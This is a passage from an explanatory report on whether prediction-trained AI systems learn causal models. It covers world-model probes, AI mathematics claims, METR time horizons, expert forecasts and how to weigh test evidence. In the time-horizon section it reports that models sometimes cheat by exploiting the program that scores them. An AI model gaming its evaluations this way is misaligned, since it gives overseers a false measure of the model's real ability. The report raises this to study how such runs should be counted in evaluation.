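LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers, and a predictor uses that list to predict the numbers the encoder will produce for a hidden or later part. Training compares the predicted numbers with the encoder's and doesn't require the model to predict the missing pixels, so the encoder can leave out details such as leaves and keep objects such as a ball. But the encoder could also produce the same numbers for every scene,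 which would make the predictions accurate but useless, so JEPA needs a safeguard against this.

It is also hard to tell what information the encoder has thrown away. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, agrees that copying pixels shouldn't be the final goal, but argues that reconstructing the scene is a good way to find out what is missing. The team thinks only tests can settle how much reconstruction matters.

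The taxi models provide a small test of a related method. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size trained on random walks. One predicted only the next turn, while the other also predicted its own next internal state. With the extra task, a probe could recover 94.8% of next intersections, up from 81.9%, and the network lost its position about half as often. But this better map hardly improved its success on detours, which rose from 77.5% to 78.5%. The comparison also can't show whether JEPA's main advantage, ignoring irrelevant detail, is real, because a list of turns contains no such detail.

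Moving to an abstract space also doesn't solve the problem of telling causes from correlations. The orbit networks that were given 100 positions found an excellent abstract description of the motion, the ellipse, but the ellipse doesn't cause the motion. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) distinguishes between models that learn from passive observation and models that also receive the actions taken and predict how the environment responds. This difference matters more for causal understanding than whether a model predicts pixels or abstract features.

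### What prediction makes a network learn

Networks that predict well evidently learn something between a correct world model and a patchwork of tricks, and where they fall in that range depends largely on the training data. The taxi model trained on random walks saw turns that no sensible driver would take, so predicting them required a map of where every street led. The models trained on shortest routes could predict well with much less of the map. Othello shows the same pattern. Probes read the board less accurately from a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games than from the one trained on random play. Vafa and colleagues also found that the championship model failed as soon as they forced unusual moves, while the random-play model continued to play almost perfectly.

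Even the better models are most accurate where accuracy helps with the next prediction. When Vafa and colleagues trained sequence models to reconstruct Othello boards, the reconstructions were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real boards. The taxi model represents intersections similarly when they allow the same legal turns. Such a model can do its original task well but fail at a new one that depends on a distinction the original task didn't require.

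These results refute the strongest version of the premise that systems trained like today's can't acquire causal understanding. Small networks trained only to predict developed internal models that they demonstrably use to work out what follows from a move. But the worlds they modeled had fixed rules, and the best training data came from random actions, which reveal consequences much as the hospital's coin flip does.

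Much text describes the usual course of events, like a set of shortest routes, but some reports experiments, accidents and mistakes. Reinforcement learning adds the model's own mistakes to what it learns from. We should therefore expect a large language model to have good causal models of some subjects and poor ones of others, and we can't tell which from its fluency.

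## What AI systems have achieved in research and long tasks

Research problems are genuinely difficult because nobody knows the answers in advance, whereas the designer of a game or a simulated greenhouse does. A correct new result therefore can't simply have been remembered. But research results are harder to interpret than test scores, because people usually help the model, companies choose which successes to announce, and outsiders don't know what the model was trained on.

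An AI system could make a great deal of progress in mathematics without ever discovering a cause, because in formal fields the rules are given and a failed attempt uses only computing time. In empirical fields such as biology, researchers have to find out what affects what, and a single experiment can take months.

### Chess and protein folding

AlphaZero and AlphaFold, two programs from Google's AI company DeepMind, are the usual examples of superhuman ability without causal understanding. In 2017, AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and beat leading programs in all three.

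The description doesn't really fit AlphaZero, because DeepMind gave it the rules. The rules of chess determine which position follows from any move, including moves nobody has played, so they are a complete causal model of the board. AlphaZero used them to look ahead before each move. It had to learn which positions were good, but not what its moves would do. DeepMind's later program MuZero played as well, but it looked ahead using a learned model of the games instead of the rules.

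AlphaFold is a better example. It predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, partly by comparing that sequence with those of related proteins. If two positions tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, since a change in one spoils the fit unless the other changes too. This correlation helps AlphaFold predict the shape without simulating how the protein folds. But when a biologist replaces one amino acid and the protein no longer folds, AlphaFold often still predicts nearly the same shape, so it is much less reliable about this intervention than about natural proteins.

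Neither AlphaZero nor AlphaFold had to discover anything about the world by experiment, and neither was general.

### From problems with answers to open problems

On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the set between those dates, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but faulty problems can't have been the main reason for the 5% score.

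Those problems had known answers. Epoch also has a set of 68 problems that nobody had solved, called FrontierMath Erdős after the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. Near-perfect scores on problems with known answers evidently do not predict well how many open problems a model will solve. Still, solving even two is remarkable if mathematicians had tried and failed.

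A problem listed as open may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that the owner of a website listing the problems didn't know about. This was a useful literature search, but it wasn't evidence that GPT-5 could solve such problems itself.

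First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, was designed to avoid this. Eleven mathematicians took ten problems from their own unpublished work and gave AI systems a week to solve them. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist first claimed an internal model had solved six, then said it had probably solved at least five. The company acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review.

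AI systems then produced results on problems that really were open. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, and bigger claims came every month after that. The table gives their status in early December 2026, except for the entry on peer review, which dates from August.

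| Announced in 2026 | Claim | Checks | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Ten results from an early version of Astra | Computer-checked proofs | Peer review |
| September | OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about equations of fluid motion | OpenAI's own formal verification | Official recognition, and how much it owes to rivals |
| October | 722 manuscripts from an unreleased OpenAI model | Computer-checked proofs for many | Correctness of many of the rest |
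| November | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude | Several independent proof checkers | What the proof means, and the prize |

### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The 722 manuscripts fall into 372 groups of related results. If each group corresponds to one problem, OpenAI got results it considered significant on about 9% of the problems it tried.

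An AI system can solve many problems and still have a low success rate. At GPT-6 Astra's rate of 2 in 68, a system that tried 4,000 problems of similar difficulty would solve about 118. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it tried to get its ten results in August. OpenAI did give such figures for its October release, which makes that release much easier to judge.

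Some of the manuscripts were wrong. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. OpenAI withdrew those three and revised 14 more, so 17 of the 722 have known problems. There are probably others, because about half of the results were published without full verification, according to a company representative cited in Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

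How much humans helped is less certain. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure, which used about as much computing power per result, on average, as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. But it didn't publish the prompts, and a long prompt could contain a lot of human mathematics. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) says people should treat such claims as unverified until they can replicate the results with the released model.

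The Navier–Stokes result raises the same doubts about what the model had to work with. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI took up the problem after hearing that two rivals were close to a solution. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on it with both Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says OpenAI got its answer by the same route. Some people also accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which it strongly denies. Even if it didn't, knowing that a solution is within reach is valuable, since mathematicians spend much of their time deciding which problems are worth attempting.

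### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, was probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. It is the claim that the Riemann zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. If this is true, the prime numbers always stay close to their expected distribution.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A small program called the kernel does the checking, using only basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says the kernel has versions in several programming languages, which matters because a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another.

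A proof that passes Lean's checker can still prove the wrong statement. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, for example, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. If someone forgets this when translating a conjecture, the Lean version may be easy to prove and have little to do with the original. Mathematicians therefore have to check the theorem's statement, even if they never read the proof.

They did so within a day, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Lean's shared mathematical library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers accepted the result. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, provided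 that set theory is sound. A physics student's claim to have found a fatal flaw got a lot of attention online, but Singal (2026), in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*, reports that everything has held up, according to experts. The certificate covers the original hypothesis, and Alpöge also claims a more general version for a family of similar functions.

Accepting this result doesn't require trusting Anthropic or Claude, unlike almost every other claim about what AI can do. But the result doesn't show who did what. According to Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, Alpöge says that he steered the work towards a promising approach and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that Claude's technical advances went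 beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Alpöge works for Anthropic, but this account doesn't flatter him, and it still gives him an important part. If choosing the approach was the hard step, Claude contributed less than the size of the proof suggests. Nobody has yet shown that Claude could have produced the proof for someone who didn't know where to start.

It is also unclear what people will learn from the proof. Fields Medal winner Terence Tao said "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*. The Clay Mathematics Institute calls the announcement historic in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), but expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. Its president says the institute hasn't decided about the $1 million prize. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut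 the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, which should make any new ideas in it easier to find.

In the simulated greenhouses, agents sometimes found a working fix without the right explanation, and the fix might have failed under other conditions. A proved theorem doesn't have that weakness, because it holds whether or not anyone understands why.

### Why mathematics needs no causal discovery

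These results are strong evidence against the claim that models can only repeat or slightly vary what they have read. No known text contained a complete proof that Claude could have copied. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alessandro Maria Masullo had privately shared a 900-page draft written without AI, but it still has gaps.

The results are much less informative about causal understanding, because the difference between seeing and doing hardly matters in mathematics. At the hospital, treated patients differed from untreated ones because doctors chose whom to treat, but whether 97 is prime doesn't depend on who picked it or why. Mathematics also has no hidden confounders, since the definitions state everything relevant. A mathematician is like someone who has the wiring diagrams of the two machines with identical records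 and only has to work out what follows from them, which may still be extremely hard.

A low success rate is also tolerable when a program can check results quickly and reliably. Suppose a system has a 3% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt and the attempts are independent. After 100 attempts, it has a 95% chance of at least one proof, and the program can discard the failures. In practice, attempts on the same problem tend to fail for the same reasons, so the true chance is lower. Biologists can't work this way. Testing 100 drugs on patients to find three that work, for example, would take years, and chance alone would make some of the other 97 look effective.

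So AI's results in mathematics support the critics who say that great capability doesn't require discovering causes, at least in formal fields. That support may not extend much beyond those fields. *Understanding AI* suggests that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems but still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Enzymes, eye disease and machine learning

Examples from empirical science are far fewer and harder to assess. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both statements can be true. Drawing a new conclusion from other people's data is useful, but the group's experiments may have supplied the causal information that the conclusion needed. To know how much Claude discovered, we would need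 to know what the group had already worked out and how much of it was in the prompt.

Robin, a system of several language model agents that the research organisation FutureHouse described in 2025, comes closer to finding causes by experiment. It looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Based on the literature, it proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cultured cells. Robin analysed the results and picked ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which helped the cells clear more debris. It then proposed measuring gene activity to find out how the drug worked.

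This is a real cycle of hypothesis, intervention and revision, on a question that the literature alone could not settle. It doesn't show that ripasudil helps patients, because the tests used cells in a dish, which lack most of what could go wrong in an eye. People chose the disease and did the laboratory work. Robin chose among known drugs and biological processes, which is easier than suspecting a cause that no one has described.

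Machine learning falls between mathematics and biology. Researchers have to experiment because nobody can deduce which training method will work best, but they control every setting and can often get a result within hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, from July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents in this field. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

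The design avoids the main problems with company announcements, since the agents couldn't have read the papers and Kirgis and colleagues reported the failures. But it covers only two cases, and authors who have answered a question in their own way may be hard to please. The result is interesting because the agents could intervene by running experiments and still didn't produce research that experts would accept. That fits the simulated repair tasks, in which the best agents mainly had trouble choosing what to try next.

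### How long a task can be

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It records how long skilled people take to do each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

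METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By those figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and other estimates put the doubling time closer to four months. By May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

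METR considers time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate drops to one half, and to find it, testers need enough tasks the model can't do. If a model can do nearly every task in the set, its horizon could be 20 hours or 200.

Researchers also disagree about how to count runs in which a model cheats, for example by exploiting the program that scores it. Suppose a model passes 60 out of 100 tasks of a certain length, but cheats in 15 of those 60. If cheating counts as success, the model passes 60% and its horizon is longer than these tasks. If cheating counts as failure, the model passes 45% and its horizon is shorter. Excluding the 15 runs gives 45 out of 85, or 53%. Counting cheating as failure is the right way to measure how much useful work a model will do, but it may underestimate the model's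 ability, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks without cheating.

The tests use computer tasks, mostly in software and related fields, where a model can try something and see the result at once. A longer horizon therefore shows that a model can stick to a plan and recover from its mistakes, which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often failed to do in the ARC-AGI-3 games. It doesn't show that the model could run a 16-hour laboratory investigation, let alone one in which no one knows what would count as success.

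### AI research by AI

If AI systems can do the research that improves AI, progress could speed up a great deal. The figures on this, which are the most directly relevant to superintelligence, come from the companies themselves. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervise that work. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

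No outsider has confirmed these figures, and both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings behind the 26%. The share of code is also a weak measure of research, because by that measure a scientist who decides what to test but has an assistant write all the code contributes nothing. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, and more than half of its agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

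Much of this work can also be done without a general understanding of causes. An agent that tries 500 versions of a training program and keeps the fastest is running real experiments, and it avoids confounding because it sets every variable itself. Such experiments can improve AI systems considerably. Whether this leads to a system that can discover causes in medicine or economics depends on whether the improved models get better at choosing experiments when each one is slow and expensive, and faster training alone doesn't ensure that they will.

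## What experts predict, and how earlier predictions of limits turned out

Test scores and new proofs show what AI systems can already do. Experts make opposite predictions about whether the same methods could lead to superintelligence. Some of them made earlier predictions that we can now compare with what happened.

### Why some researchers expect current methods to stall

Yann LeCun thinks that LLMs learn too little about the physical world. He told the news agency AFP that making LLMs bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he listed four abilities that LLMs lack or have only in a primitive form: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning.

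LeCun compares a language model with a child. A person would need half a million years to read the 30 trillion or so words in a model's training text, The Decoder reports, but a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through the eyes, roughly 10^14 bytes. The child understands gravity, yet LeCun complains that no robot can clear the dinner table. The article's figures are inconsistent, since 20 megabytes per second through the optic nerve would give the child about ten times as much data, but the higher figure would strengthen his argument. A better objection is that children who are blind from birth also learn that unsupported objects fall. They learn this by handling things, so the chance to act may matter more than the amount of visual data.

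Gary Marcus thinks neural networks are unreliable because they do well on cases that resemble their training data and badly on others. He thinks more data widens the range of cases they handle well but doesn't remove the problem.

Richard Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, objects that LLMs don't learn from experience. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods with more computing power beat methods that rely on human knowledge. People often quote it in support of scaling, but Sutton thinks LLMs rely on human knowledge too, since they start from human text. His objection fits the first stage of training better than the later ones, in which a model does learn from the results of its own attempts,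 though this learning mostly stops once the developer releases the model.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start his own company, helped make scaling the standard approach, but now says the field is returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a collection of such remarks, quotes him doubting that making models 100 times bigger would transform everything. He told Patel about a model that fixes a bug by introducing a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. He was puzzled that the same models do so well on difficult tests, and concluded that they generalise much worse than people.

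### Those who expect current methods to go most of the way

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues mostly from the trend. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him as saying that anyone who eyeballs the rate of improvement would think "we'll get there by 2026 or 2027". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), a report by a US computing research group, quotes him on how predictable the gains are. On a logarithmic curve, each equal step in intelligence takes ten times the resources of the last, so optimists can call this steady progress where sceptics call it diminishing returns.

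When an interviewer asked Jerry Tworek, then one of OpenAI's research leaders, whether the transformer (the type of network behind LLMs) was the last thing needed, he said he was "pretty sure it isn't". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs". Fortune (2026) reports that the gaps he lists include learning continuously, learning from a few examples, long-term memory and planning. He also thinks AI must come up with its own important conjectures, which he considers much harder than proving other people's.

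That list overlaps a good deal with LeCun's. Their main disagreement is that Hassabis expects to add to the present system, while LeCun wants to replace the part that predicts words or pixels.

### Why a missing breakthrough need not mean a long wait

The claim that LLMs alone will not suffice is not a prediction of when someone will find what is missing. In October 2024, LeCun wrote that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade, and said that Altman's estimate at the time was about the same. Sutskever expects that in 5 to 20 years there will be a system that learns as well as a person.

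Some researchers think AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough but is also close or already here. Cybernews, a website, ran a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. Fifty-four (52.4%) thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, and only 20 thought current methods were definitely enough. But 68 thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. These two groups total 122, so at least 19 people must have given both answers.

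This limits what we can infer about dates from the argument about causal understanding. Even if today's training methods could never produce superintelligence, developers could change them, as they did when they added reinforcement learning and tools to text prediction.

### Predictions of what models would never do

In January 2022, Yann LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. He believed that no text in the world explains this. GPT-4 came out fourteen months later and answered such questions easily.

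LeCun wrongly assumed that a model can learn only what some text states outright. People rarely write that objects move with the tables they sit on, but they do write about drinks on trays, luggage on trolleys and passengers on trains, and a network can generalise from these. Pearl had made a similar mistake about causal information in text. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), an interview in the journal *Dædalus*, LeCun admits he was surprised by how well simple prediction works for text. He had spent at least ten years trying something similar with video. The failure of his table example doesn't refute his wider view, because a model that can describe what happens to the object may be unable to control a robot that carries it.

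Marcus has had the same trouble with particular examples. In 2020, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Later models handle that story, and Marcus finds new mistakes in them. His general claim that some strange failures will remain is much less likely to be proved wrong than any of the examples, but it is also much less informative.

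Marcus's bets require him to make specific predictions. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (June 2022), Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk over his view that AGI was likely by 2029. Marcus had proposed five tasks as a test, including answering questions about a novel and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. By early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of his tasks before 2030.

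Marcus chose harder tasks for his next bet, against Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms: Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least 8 of 10 tasks by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, the bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91% (20,000 out of 22,000). In January 2025, the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed a 17% chance that Brundage would win.

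Three of the ten tasks are to write a Pulitzer-calibre book, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay and make a Nobel-calibre discovery. Brundage wins only if AI does at least eight of the ten, so it has to do at least one of these three, with little or no human help. The list also includes learning new video games and formalising proofs, on which AI systems have since made a lot of progress. Marcus could win even if AI does the other seven tasks, so a win for him would be weak evidence that the methods had stalled.

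### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI test scores. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a forecasting contest that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started in 2021. Forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, they expected 57% and the best model got 67.5%. They underestimated progress again in the follow-up contest, where experts in the field did even worse. But in the 2021 contest, progress was slower than forecast on a test of whether image classifiers withstand small, deliberate changes to a picture. Of the contest's tests, this was the closest to measuring robustness, where causal knowledge should matter most.

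The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. One such miss could be bad luck, but nearly all the misses on mathematics have been underestimates of AI.

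In 2025, the institute asked its expert panel about much harder mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel mostly expected far less progress than the heads of AI companies, who were saying superintelligence was imminent, but the experts also disagreed a lot with one another.

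One of the panel's later forecasts was nearly reached before the survey closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the length of the longest software task that a model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at 3.1 hours. Over four fifths of the growth that the experts expected by December had appeared within three weeks.

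The same experts predicted that AI would be able to do 8-hour tasks in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2028. Getting from 3.1 hours to 8 takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than six months if the time horizon doubles every four months. The experts therefore either expected growth to slow sharply or did not trust the trend.

### Optimistic predictions that failed

In 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet against this, and *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* reports that an investor raised the stake to $10 million. Musk never took the bet, and at the end of 2025 AI was clearly not smarter than every human. Marcus had not risked much, though, because in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* he asked whether AI would do everything on his lists by then, and granted that it might do a few of the things.

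Amodei has also predicted faster progress than occurred. In March 2025, he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic's figure for its own code in May 2026 was "over 80%", and Anthropic presumably uses AI more than most companies do.

An older example bears more directly on causal understanding. In 2016, the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years deep learning would read scans better than they do. Hospitals still train radiologists, whose job also includes a lot besides reading scans. Programs did learn to read many kinds of scan, but some did worse at a new hospital because they had relied on image features that depended on where the scan was taken.

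OpenAI has met some of its ambitious targets, at least by its own standard. In October 2025, it set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and it announced one that September.

On this record, sceptics have tended to be wrong when they said AI could not do a specific task with a clear right answer, and optimists when they predicted the date by which AI would replace people across a whole occupation or more. Both groups could make these errors if tests leave out much of what makes real work hard.

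### What the surveys asked

The main surveys give very different dates, partly because they asked different questions.

| Who answered, and when | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and students, by March 2025 | Will "scaling up current AI approaches" yield AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
| 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | When will there be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people? | 2042 |
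| Researchers in the same survey | When will there be a 50% chance that every occupation can be automated? | 2098 |
| AI experts, April–May 2026 | If most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, when will that be? | 2050 (superforecasters: 2047) |

The first row comes from a survey for a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 respondents, two thirds of them mainly in academia. The question covers all current approaches, although the result is often quoted as a judgment on LLMs. It is unclear whether respondents counted the reinforcement learning and tools that developers have added since. Respondents could choose which topics to answer, so those with strong views on AGI may be overrepresented.

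The next two rows come from a survey described in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by the research project AI Impacts. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the 50% date for tasks as 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Each revision moved the date earlier, whereas researchers who had been weighing the evidence properly should have revised in both directions. However, each survey reached a different group of people, so the changes may partly reflect who responded.

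Machines that can do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the 56-year gap between the two answers makes little sense. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), respondents were told to think about "feasibility, not adoption", so slow adoption should not explain the gap. Portfolio reports that the researchers don't know why it is so large. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and the researchers think that staff at the leading companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

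The last row is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It counts a system as AGI only if the system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Falling short in a single occupation would therefore be enough to delay AGI by this definition.

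The date is also conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The experts gave a 50% chance that, if this happens, it will happen by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The overall chance passes 50% only in the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because it combines medians from two questions.

None of these questions is about causal reasoning alone. IBM's *Beyond big models* reports that most of the researchers AAAI surveyed want AI to have a deeper understanding of cause and effect, but the survey question about scaling didn't mention causes. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* instead attributes the concern to the 24 researchers who wrote the AAAI report, who listed it alongside long-term planning, continual learning and memory. The report's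 chapter on robots comes closest to Pearl's argument. It says passive systems typically learn correlations, while systems with bodies can test and revise causal models, though a body is "not strictly necessary" for this.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. This survey question comes closer to causal discovery, because many Nobel prizes in science reward the discovery of a cause. The staff know more about the systems but also have a financial interest in them, and we can't tell from the survey which of these explains the gap.

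### How much weight expert judgment deserves

A good experiment should count for far more than an expert's opinion. Once anyone could test LeCun's claim about the table by asking a model, his standing in the field was no reason to keep believing it. Similarly, the 76% in the AAAI survey has little bearing on whether models can discover causes in an unfamiliar game, because researchers have since tested that directly.

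Expert judgment matters more for questions that nobody can test yet, such as whether progress on games and proofs will carry over to biology. Even there, agreement among a large majority is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts have mostly read the same papers and may share the same blind spots. Experts' reasons are often more useful than their dates. LeCun explained why he thought a model could not learn about the table, so its success also counted against his explanation. A median forecast of 2050 has no single explanation behind it, so if AGI arrives in 2035 or 2070, we will learn little about whether causal reasoning was the obstacle.

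## What would count as evidence of progress

Optimists and sceptics often draw opposite conclusions from the same result. To help judge between them, we can ask how much more likely the result would be from a system that has the ability in question than from one that lacks it. If both would get a high score on a test, a high score is almost no evidence of the ability.

### Weighing passes and failures

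In an invented example, 100 of 200 models can discover causes by experiment and 100 can't, and we don't know which are which. On a loose test, 95 of the able models pass, but so do 80 of the others, so a pass should raise our confidence that a model has the ability only from 50% to 54% (95 out of 175). On a strict test, 70 of the able models pass and only 5 of the others do, so a pass should raise our confidence to 93% (70 out of 75).

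| Test | Able models that pass | Other models that pass | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Strict | 70% | 5% | 93% | 24% |

Failing the loose test is slightly stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability than failing the strict one, because hardly any model that has the ability fails the loose test. Failing a test can therefore be good evidence that a model lacks an ability, even if passing it is poor evidence that the model has it.

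Passing about fifteen loose tests would justify as much confidence as passing the strict test once, but only if the tests are independent. If the same shortcut works on all fifteen, they provide little more evidence than one. The resulting confidence also depends on the starting estimate. A sceptic who gave the model a 10% chance of having the ability should raise that to 12% if it passes the loose test, or to 61% if it passes the strict one.

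The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* breaks this rule in a common way. It treats the score as clear evidence that leading models were far below human-level general intelligence, but adds that a human-level score would not be evidence of general intelligence. Taken literally, these claims contradict each other. If generally intelligent systems fail the test less often than others, they also pass it more often, so a pass is at least some evidence of general intelligence, though it may be very weak, as on the loose test.

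Researchers can estimate the pass rates for a real test by giving it to a program that plainly lacks the ability, like the simple classifier that did so well on CLadder, and to people who plainly have it.

### What makes a test strong

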